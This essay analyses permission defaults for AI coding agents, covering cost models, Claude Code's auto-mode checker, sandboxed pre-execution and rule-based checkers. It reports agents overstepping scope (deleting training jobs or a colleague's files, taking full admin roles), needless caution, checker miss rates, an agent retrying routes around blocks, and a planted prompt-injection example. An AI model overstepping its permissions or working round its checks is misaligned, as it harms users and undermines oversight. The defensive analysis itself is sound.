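Very different risks can have the same average loss of $5,000. Suppose that 99 out of 100 harmful actions cost $100 each and the other costs $490,100. The average is still $5,000, so none of the results above change. But a large loss would occur only once per 50,000 unmapped actions, on average. Until the first large loss, allowing unmapped actions would seem to cost about $200 per 1,000 actions, and refusing them would seem to waste nearly $4,000.

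Even if 1,000 unmapped actions have done no harm, the team can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 0.3%. Allowing becomes cheaper when *p* is below 0.08%, and the team would need about 3,750 harmless actions in a row to be 95% confident of that. Both figures assume that the team noticed every leak.

A small company may not survive a loss that a large one can absorb, so it has reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) accounts for this by proposing an insurance premium that covers the expected loss plus a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In one example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then changes a live database. The expected loss is $6,453, but the premium is $12,324, nearly all of it due to the database change. These figures, like the paper's other dollar amounts, come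 from scenarios rather than insurance claims.

If a company doubles *H* to account for such losses, refusing an action becomes cheaper than allowing it at a harm rate of 0.04% instead of 0.08%.

Insurance works by spreading losses among many customers, which fails when they all suffer at once. A faulty model update, for example, could lead thousands of agents to make the same mistake. Suppose the chance of such a year is *q*, and the average loss per customer is *S* in that year and *I* in an ordinary one. As Xu and colleagues show, the variance of the average loss never falls below:

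*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

If an insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $10,000 per customer, and otherwise loses $100 per customer, the standard deviation of its annual loss is about $985 per customer, however many customers it has.

These arguments favour refusing an unclassified action over allowing it, but they give little support for asking a reviewer to approve it. Reviewers who miss 86.4% of harmful actions leave most of the risk of a very large loss in place, unless the most dangerous actions are also the easiest to spot.

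### How often do unmapped actions do harm?

No published figure measures *p* directly. The closest is probably from Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its API, of which Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. If unmapped actions were similar and only irreversible ones did lasting damage, a *p* of 0.2% would mean that one irreversible action in four was harmful. That seems high, because most irreversible actions are things people want, such as sending an email to a customer.

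However, unmapped actions may be riskier than average, because users and makers have already put many routine actions on allow lists. Anthropic also couldn't tell which of the calls were simulations.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests a lower rate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests. That is at most one session in 10,000. If *p* were that low, allowing would be the best default in the example. But the monitor looks for signs of misalignment, so it may not flag an honest mistake about which database is live, and serious mistakes of that kind are the most important ones to include in *p*.

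Anthropic has also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages are far too high to use as *p*, because Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The comparison between the two modes is more useful, though different people may have used each mode for different work.

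Benchmarks give much higher rates of harm because their designers look for it. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), leading agents completed 95.1% of the tasks but only 37.0% without causing harm. Its tasks are meant to expose agents that damage something while finishing a harmless job, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

The definition of harm matters too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, and left unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. An unwanted script might take a minute to delete, so anyone who counts it as harm has to use a much smaller *H*. Combining the 79% with the harm from losing a database would be a serious mistake.

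*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed safety failures from public bug reports and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks, not attacks. Incidents like these show that the danger exists but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without a failure over the same period.

*H* varies even more than *p*. Deleting a scratch file may cost the user nothing. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode blocked it. If 400 processors rented at $3 an hour had lost a day's work, the loss would have been about $29,000.

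### What reviews and refusals cost

No published study seems to have measured how long people spend on a permission prompt. Xu and colleagues assume that review costs $20 per task for a customer whose agent mostly reads, $80 for a software company and $220 for a financial firm. If a task has 40 unmapped actions, $20 works out to 50 cents per action, as in the example, and $220 to $5.50. At $5.50, a review would cost more than the $4 loss from a needless refusal, so refusing would always be cheaper than asking.

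Asking for a review takes the reviewer's time and may also make the agent wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that needs an answer from a busy person and adds the expected wait to the cost of asking. Suppose a user looks at the screen in one minute out of ten, so the agent waits ten minutes on average, and each idle minute costs $0.10. The cost of a review then rises from $0.50 to $1.50, and the cost of asking about 1,000 actions rises from $9,140 to $10,140, which is more than the cost of allowing them.

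Anthropic reports that among companies that have adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval). Part of the difference may come from time saved on permission prompts. But people who choose auto mode may be more enthusiastic users to begin with, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the changes are.

The cost of a needless refusal depends on whether the session can continue. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, Anthropic says the cost is "a single retry", which could be well under $4. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, so if each mistake ended the session instead, a session with 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of ending early.

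A default that refuses every unmapped action leaves an agent fewer ways around a block than auto mode does, because the alternatives may be unmapped too. However, users can lose less time to refusals as they add rules. The first refusal of `npm test` might take a user several minutes to understand and fix, but once a rule allows the command, later runs cause no further delay.

Needless caution can reduce the quality of work as well as delay it. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for needless caution with 200 pairs of coding tasks. In one version of each task, a fact in the instructions or the code made a precaution unnecessary, for example by showing that lost data could be regenerated. The other version removed or reversed that fact. Across eight models, agents took the unnecessary precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, even with the evidence in front of them. For example,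 they ran extra tests or asked the user to confirm a decision already made.

Overcautious runs usually passed the automatic tests, but developers would have accepted only 38% of those that passed without changes, compared with 78% of the other successful runs. Twenty developers rated 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. If each rejected result took ten minutes to fix at $90 an hour, the 40-point gap would cost $6 per run.

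Luo and colleagues studied precautions that agents chose for themselves, not actions that a permission system blocked, so the $6 is not an estimate of *B*. Still, their results suggest that a count of completed tasks would miss part of the cost of caution. They also suggest that specifying how much checking is enough can reduce that cost. Agents checked too much in 26% of runs with such instructions, compared with 79% without them.

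### Which secrecy evidence carries over to agents

The record of government classification is most useful for predicting the direction of mistakes. The percentages officials gave Congress in 2004 were guesses, but Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* reports that people who ran the system agreed it erred towards secrecy.

In this model, lopsided incentives like those of classification officials could distort the choice of a default for agents. A security team that is held responsible only for harm will behave as if *B* were close to zero, so refusing looks cheapest at almost any harm rate. A user who bears the full cost of every delay but only a tenth of the damage will behave as if *H* were $500, so allowing looks cheapest. Both could be responding sensibly to their own costs while the company as a whole loses money.

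Putting off decisions is also expensive, because if a default sends every doubtful case to a person, somebody must eventually clear the queue. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the classification appeals panel decided on 33 documents in fiscal 2024, and agencies reported 23 full-time jobs for its cases. If each job cost $150,000, that is about $105,000 per document.

This exaggerates the cost of a single decision, because the staff also worked on cases that the panel hadn't reached, and one document can run to many pages. An approval prompt is also far quicker to answer than an appeal, but a queue of either has its own cost.

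The secrecy record can't be used to estimate *p*, because the share of documents that contain real secrets is no evidence of how often an agent's commands do damage. It also can't be used to estimate a false positive rate for agents. Even for documents, the false positive rate could be 0.5% if half of all secrets were needless.

Official reviews also differ on how often government classifiers are wrong. When government employees formally challenged classification decisions in fiscal 2017, agencies upheld 88% and overturned 8% at least partly, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. But the appeals panel has overruled agencies at least partly on most of the documents it considered. Different people reviewed different cases, so both results can be right, but neither gives an error rate for classification in general, let alone for AI agents.

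### $18 billion a year, but no price for overclassification

The secrecy system provides no value for *B* because nobody has worked out what a needless secret costs. The government does estimate its total spending on classification, which was $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017. Companies with classified contracts spent another $1.49 billion. Ten years earlier, the combined figure was $9.91 billion. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the official report included no judgment on whether this was too much, too little or about right.

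Dividing the $18.39 billion by that year's 49.4 million classification decisions gives an average of about $370 per decision, but avoiding one unnecessary decision wouldn't save that much. Most of the money is spent on background checks, buildings, computer security and management. These protect all secrets, old and new, whether or not they needed to be classified, so an agency that classified one fewer memo would still need the same guards and safe.

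For the same reason, an estimate that half of all secrets are needless doesn't mean that the government wastes $9 billion a year. The saving could be much smaller, since much of the spending wouldn't change. The total harm could be much larger, because the budget leaves out the damage done when a police force never sees a warning. For an agent, the equivalent of these budgets is the cost of running the permission system, while *B* is the value of the work the system stops.

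Even the spending figures are unreliable. In its 2017 report, the oversight office recommended that agencies include classification costs in their budget requests and that the government consider making them a separate budget line. Its 2018 report left out the cost figures, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). The office has since collected some cost data again, but swings in reported spending on clearance investigations make the data hard to trust.

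A company that uses agents could measure *B* by randomly assigning similar teams to different defaults for a few weeks, then comparing how long their tasks took and how much of the work they had to redo. Measuring *p* and *H* would take far longer, because the losses that matter most might not happen during the trial.

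## Can a default between allowing and refusing do better?

A default between allowing and refusing can probably do better, but how much better depends on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do. A system can try an unmapped action in a sandbox, have a second model judge it, or block it but let the agent continue. In the tests with the best results, such methods stopped more than 80% of harmful actions and blocked 1% or less of harmless ones. But when requests were vague, the checkers in three products approved more than half of the actions that exceeded what the user had allowed.

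### Whether someone can undo the action

A default can depend on what an unmapped action would do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how easy they are to reverse. It leaves each institution to choose its own controls, so the last column of the table below shows only one possible default.

| Class | Example | Reversible? | Possible default |
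|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable | Run |
| A2 Analyse | Run a simulation in memory | Not applicable | Run |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email without sending it | Fully | Run |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest which case to handle first | Fully | Run |
| A5 Write internally | Update customer records | Yes | Run and log |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code | Partly | Ask a second model |
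| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hardly | Ask a person |
| A8 Make a limited transaction | Block a card | Partly | Ask a person |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No | Refuse |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect | Refuse |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds risk | Refuse |
| A12 Delegate | Give another agent credentials | Adds risk | Refuse |

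Deletion has no class of its own. The volume deletion at PocketOS fits best under A11, where this default would have refused it, but deleting a customer's record could be classified as an ordinary A5 update. Reading a private key falls in the lowest class, as it does in Younesi's scheme. Hsu and colleagues rate the sensitivity of the data separately, and a default would need to take sensitivity into account too.

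Several agents can also jointly complete an action that none of them is allowed to take alone. For example, one retrieves account data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. Hsu and colleagues would assign a class to the combined action and test the system as a whole, neither of which is possible when checking each call separately.

### Running the command before judging it

The text of a shell command often doesn't show whether its effects are reversible. For example, `make clean && make` usually deletes old build files and rebuilds the project, but *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose settings make the same command delete the source code and the repository's history.

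Their system, CAPER, therefore runs each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command with the network off and records changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of credentials.
3. A second model gets a short report of these effects and compares them with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. Otherwise CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

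Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six other systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On 682 tasks that a careless agent could complete harmfully, 6.7% of runs with CAPER ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. On 102 tasks in which a tool contained hidden destructive code, 7.8% of runs with CAPER ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Each of these 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and CAPER blocked only one of the harmless versions. Each system had only one attempt at each task. Auto mode also ran with an OpenAI model as its checker, so this is not quite a test of Anthropic's product.

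CAPER can't undo anything that has left the container, so it turns the network off. That would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which was a single web request. It would also block a legitimate `git push`, which the agent would then have to make some other way. A sandbox is therefore a good default for unmapped commands that work locally, such as `npm test`, but for emails, payments and changes to a live service it can only refuse or pass the decision on.

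### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), relies mainly on a second model that reads the proposed call. It checks calls in this order:

1. **Safe tools and the user's rules.** File reads and searches run, as do calls that match a narrow allow rule.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These run too.
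3. **A fast filter.** For everything else, a model answers yes or no to blocking the call. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking, and it doesn't write out any reasoning.
4. **A slower check.** If the filter wants to block the call, the model gets the same input again, this time with instructions to reason carefully. The second answer decides.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and it leaves out the output because that may contain an attacker's instructions. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the checker therefore can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since restored a little context. For example, the checker now receives the state of the repository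 before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

In the earlier failing-test example, `npm test` would reach the fast filter, which should let it through. The forced push falls under a built-in rule against overwriting history, and a request to fix a test doesn't authorise it. Since the model classifies commands by what they do, writing the push as `git -C . push --force` shouldn't change the result.

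According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by 12 November 2026, up from only three plans before. Sessions without a user interface still start in Manual.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 invented ones |
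|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check avoids needlessly blocking about 810 of the 10,000 harmless calls, but lets through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. With so few real examples of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

It's unclear whether the slower check is worth adding. With the previous section's illustrative costs, and ignoring the cost of running the model, 1,000 unmapped actions would cost about $1,000 with the fast filter alone and $1,700 with both checks, well below the $3,992 for refusing everything. But Claude Code returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session, and people who approve prompts by hand catch far fewer dangerous commands. An average session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless calls with the fast filter alone, compared with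 5,000 with both checks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't mentioned a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's instructions, but every change made something else worse.

Later tests gave lower miss rates, though on different material. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, attacked auto mode with invented examples. Anthropic strengthened the checker in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the rate in ordinary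 use, and it hasn't published a newer figure for real overreaching actions.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. The gap held at every level of severity, but this comparison is harder to interpret because people may save manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, the manual sessions would contain more harm even if both modes were equally safe.

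Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but false positives alone could produce that rate. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of a needless block. The Gusto figure therefore doesn't show that auto mode is doing useful work, although Anthropic presents it as a sign of that.

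Auto mode may also contribute less to resisting attacks than it appears to. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it, so the models resisted nearly all of those on their own.

### When the user never states the limit

The least favorable results come from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to touch. The products' own checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions the key did not allow. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones.

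In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user didn't say whose files they were. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

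| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: before | After | Permitted actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the first run because the checkers don't always give the same answer. Claude Code's figures are also based on only 24 forbidden actions.

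When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions across 384 runs. A clear request may therefore help more than a better checker. But Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the answer key, so each rule set exactly the right limit. Users can't be that precise about a task whose steps they don't yet know.

A cautious checker could have detected that the request was vague, though it seems harsh to blame the checkers for breaking unwritten rules. Anthropic already instructs auto mode to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, but the checker still approved about half of these actions.

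A stronger model didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower check, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no answer. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but needless blocks on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. A checker therefore needs its own default for when it gives no answer, and in this case that default accounted for most of the change in results.

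### Letting fixed rules make the final decision

A model that approves or blocks actions directly can be hard to audit. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have the model describe each call and leave the decision to fixed rules. The model answers five questions:

- Does the user want an action, or just a conversation?
- How clear is the user's goal?
- Could the call do irreversible harm or disclose private data?
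- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Do the call's details, such as the recipient of a payment, follow from the request?

The software goes through its rules in order and applies the first that fits. If none fits, it denies the call and tells the agent why. Each question has between two and four possible answers, which makes 96 combinations. A designer can review them all in advance, which is impossible with a list of commands.

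Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. The agent finds a note that an attacker, Eve, planted in Alice's transaction history with instructions to pay Eve instead. The payment tool serves Alice's goal, but choosing Eve as the recipient doesn't follow from Alice's request, so the rules deny that payment and the agent then pays Bob.

MetaPermit let no malicious call through in 7,545 simulated attacks on each of two models, but it cut the share of tasks that one of them, Qwen3-235B, completed from 62% to 50%. On open-ended tasks, such as shopping or managing code on GitHub, the share fell from 45–69% to 9–19%. These are also the tasks where an agent is most likely to take an action that nobody foresaw.

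Fixed rules don't make the verdicts fully predictable either, because the model's answers vary. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% when the model decided directly. The rules also can't detect a wrong description, so if the model describes a live database as a test copy, they will consistently give the wrong verdict. The tests used planted instructions, so they don't measure how often accidental mistakes like this get past the rules.

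### Calling a person when the model is unsure

In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025) propose that a model approve new tasks only when both the risk and its own uncertainty are low. A company gives each tool a risk score, and a task takes the score of its riskiest tool. The model then rates its uncertainty from 0 to 1. In their example, a person must review any task with a risk above 8 out of 10 or an uncertainty above 0.6.

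An agent's plan to count new sales leads and post the total gets scores of 3 and 0.1, so the agent goes ahead. A plan to isolate a hacked database and restore a backup gets 9.5 and 0.75, so a security analyst has to approve it. The analyst sees the whole plan and the reason for the review, which provide more information than a single command would.

Fleming and colleagues report no experiments, and the design works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. In Yan's simulation, most of the remaining misses were high-confidence errors, so sending doubtful cases to a person did little to reduce them.

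The model could instead judge the same action several times and ask a person when its answers differ. This might happen often. MetaPermit's verdict varied on 58% of the queries that Ma and colleagues repeated, although a system that compared only two or three answers would find fewer disagreements.

An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a simpler version before auto mode existed. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped the project once auto mode came out, so there are no results on how well people judged the actions sent to them.

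### Refusals the agent can recover from

A needless refusal does less damage if the agent can continue, so auto mode gives the agent a reason for each block and calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request, and a narrower role would still have done the job.

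Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude finds another way. CAPER also returns a reason, and restoring the snapshot keeps the agent from continuing from a half-finished change. Wu and colleagues gave most of the rival systems the same feedback, so their comparison doesn't show how much the feedback helps.

The weakness is that every new attempt is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. Suppose an agent keeps pursuing a harmful goal and tries three different routes, and the checker misses 17% of such attempts. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is:

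1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

At a miss rate of 7%, the chance is still about 20%. Most agents probably wouldn't persist like this after a clear explanation, and a checker that recognises the first attempt may well recognise the others. But the calculation is a reason to keep the limit on consecutive blocks low.

It is safer to block actions that could cause the worst outcomes, with no option to approve them. Auto mode now has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add their own hard denies, but like any refusal, each one can block harmless actions.

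### Provisional labels in secrecy and medicine

A system can also treat an unmapped action as high-risk at first and give someone a way to change the label. US law does this with medical devices. Even a simple new device starts in the highest of three risk classes if nothing comparable is on the market. Its maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a lower class through a "De Novo" request. These requests are for devices that lesser controls can make reasonably safe and effective, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

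Secrecy rules have similar exits, which differ in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

| Exit | Who must act | Time allowed or taken | Recorded use | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's rule for doubtful information | An official with authority to classify | 30 days | No known count | Stays protected |
| Automatic declassification | An agency that wants to keep the secret | 25 years | 55% of 83 million pages released after review in fiscal 2017 | Becomes public |
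| Secrecy appeals | The requester, then the agency and the appeals panel | A year for the agency's first answer, 180 days for an appeal within the agency | 33 documents decided in fiscal 2024 | Stays secret |
| De Novo request | The device's maker | About nine months on average | 28 granted of 50 decided, from fiscal 2025 | Stays in the highest class |

The figures for devices come from FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). FDA was still considering 12 other requests from fiscal 2025, so the average time will probably rise. Of the 72 requests from fiscal 2024 that FDA accepted for review, it granted 29 and declined 18. The other 25 ended without a ruling.

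Few devices need the De Novo route. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 27 De Novo authorisations in 2025, against 3,238 through the ordinary route for devices that resemble an existing one. This is partly because each De Novo grant creates a new type of device. Later products of that type can usually take the ordinary route, so FDA doesn't have to settle the same question again.

De Novo requests used to be much harder to make, because a maker first had to apply through the ordinary route and fail. According to MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, FDA granted roughly 5 to 15 requests a year under that rule, 19 in 2013 after makers could apply directly, and about 30 a year soon afterwards. Decisions also became faster, taking 651 days on average for requests received in fiscal 2009 and 186 for those from 2013. But the average had already fallen to 250 days for 2012, and it was back up to 277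 for 2025, so direct applications can't explain all of the change.

FDA's 150-day target excludes time spent waiting for the maker. FDA met the target for 71 of the 72 requests from fiscal 2024, but because of that exclusion, those requests took 248 days on average.

Even so, that is far quicker than the secrecy appeals, where more than 1,200 cases are waiting. One difference is that device makers pay fees and FDA commits to targets in return. An agency that keeps a document secret faces little consequence for missing a deadline. The requester may take the case to the appeals panel, which can send it back and give the agency another year for its first answer (ISOO, 2026), and the document stays secret throughout.

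The panel's decisions are supposed to affect later cases too. Agencies must change their classification guides to match them, and ISOO now plans to check that they have. If that works, one ruling could prevent many later mistakes.

### An exit for agent actions

A similar exit for unmapped actions would need an owner, a deadline and a way to record each decision as a rule. These parts exist, but nobody seems to have tested such an exit.

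For example, the first time an agent proposes `npm test`, the system labels it high-risk, runs it only in a sandbox and sends a request to a named maintainer of the project's rules. The request shows the command, the task and what happened in the sandbox. The maintainer replies by the end of the next working day, and the system saves the answer as a rule for that command in that project, so no new request is needed when another agent proposes it.

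The owner should also be held partly responsible for delays. A security team that is held responsible only for accidents has little reason to clear its queue, as the secrecy record suggests. The agent's users shouldn't have to prove that a request failed elsewhere before they can reach the owner, since a similar requirement probably kept many device makers away.

**The deadline** needs a rule for what happens if the owner misses it. The system could allow a reversible action and pass an irreversible one to the owner's manager. Unlike FDA's clock, the deadline should cover the user's whole wait. Even a day is long for an agent in the middle of a task, so the sandbox has to let most work continue in the meantime.

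**The record** saves time by letting the owner review each kind of action once. Suppose 1,000 unmapped actions consist of 50 recurring kinds. Reviewing every action for 20 seconds takes about five and a half hours. In the same time, the owner could spend more than six minutes on each kind, enough to read a script or check what a token can do. This advantage disappears if nearly every unmapped action is different.

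Claude Code's "don't ask again" button already turns a decision into a rule with no end date, but the person who clicks it is usually in a hurry. Hsu and colleagues require a named owner and a period of validity for their description of what an agent may do, and they list changes that cancel it, such as a new tool or wider credentials. They also suggest that approval could lapse after a set number of days unless someone renews it based on new evidence. Applying this to individual rules would limit permission creep, but if too many rules expired at once, the owner would have the same long queue to click through as before.
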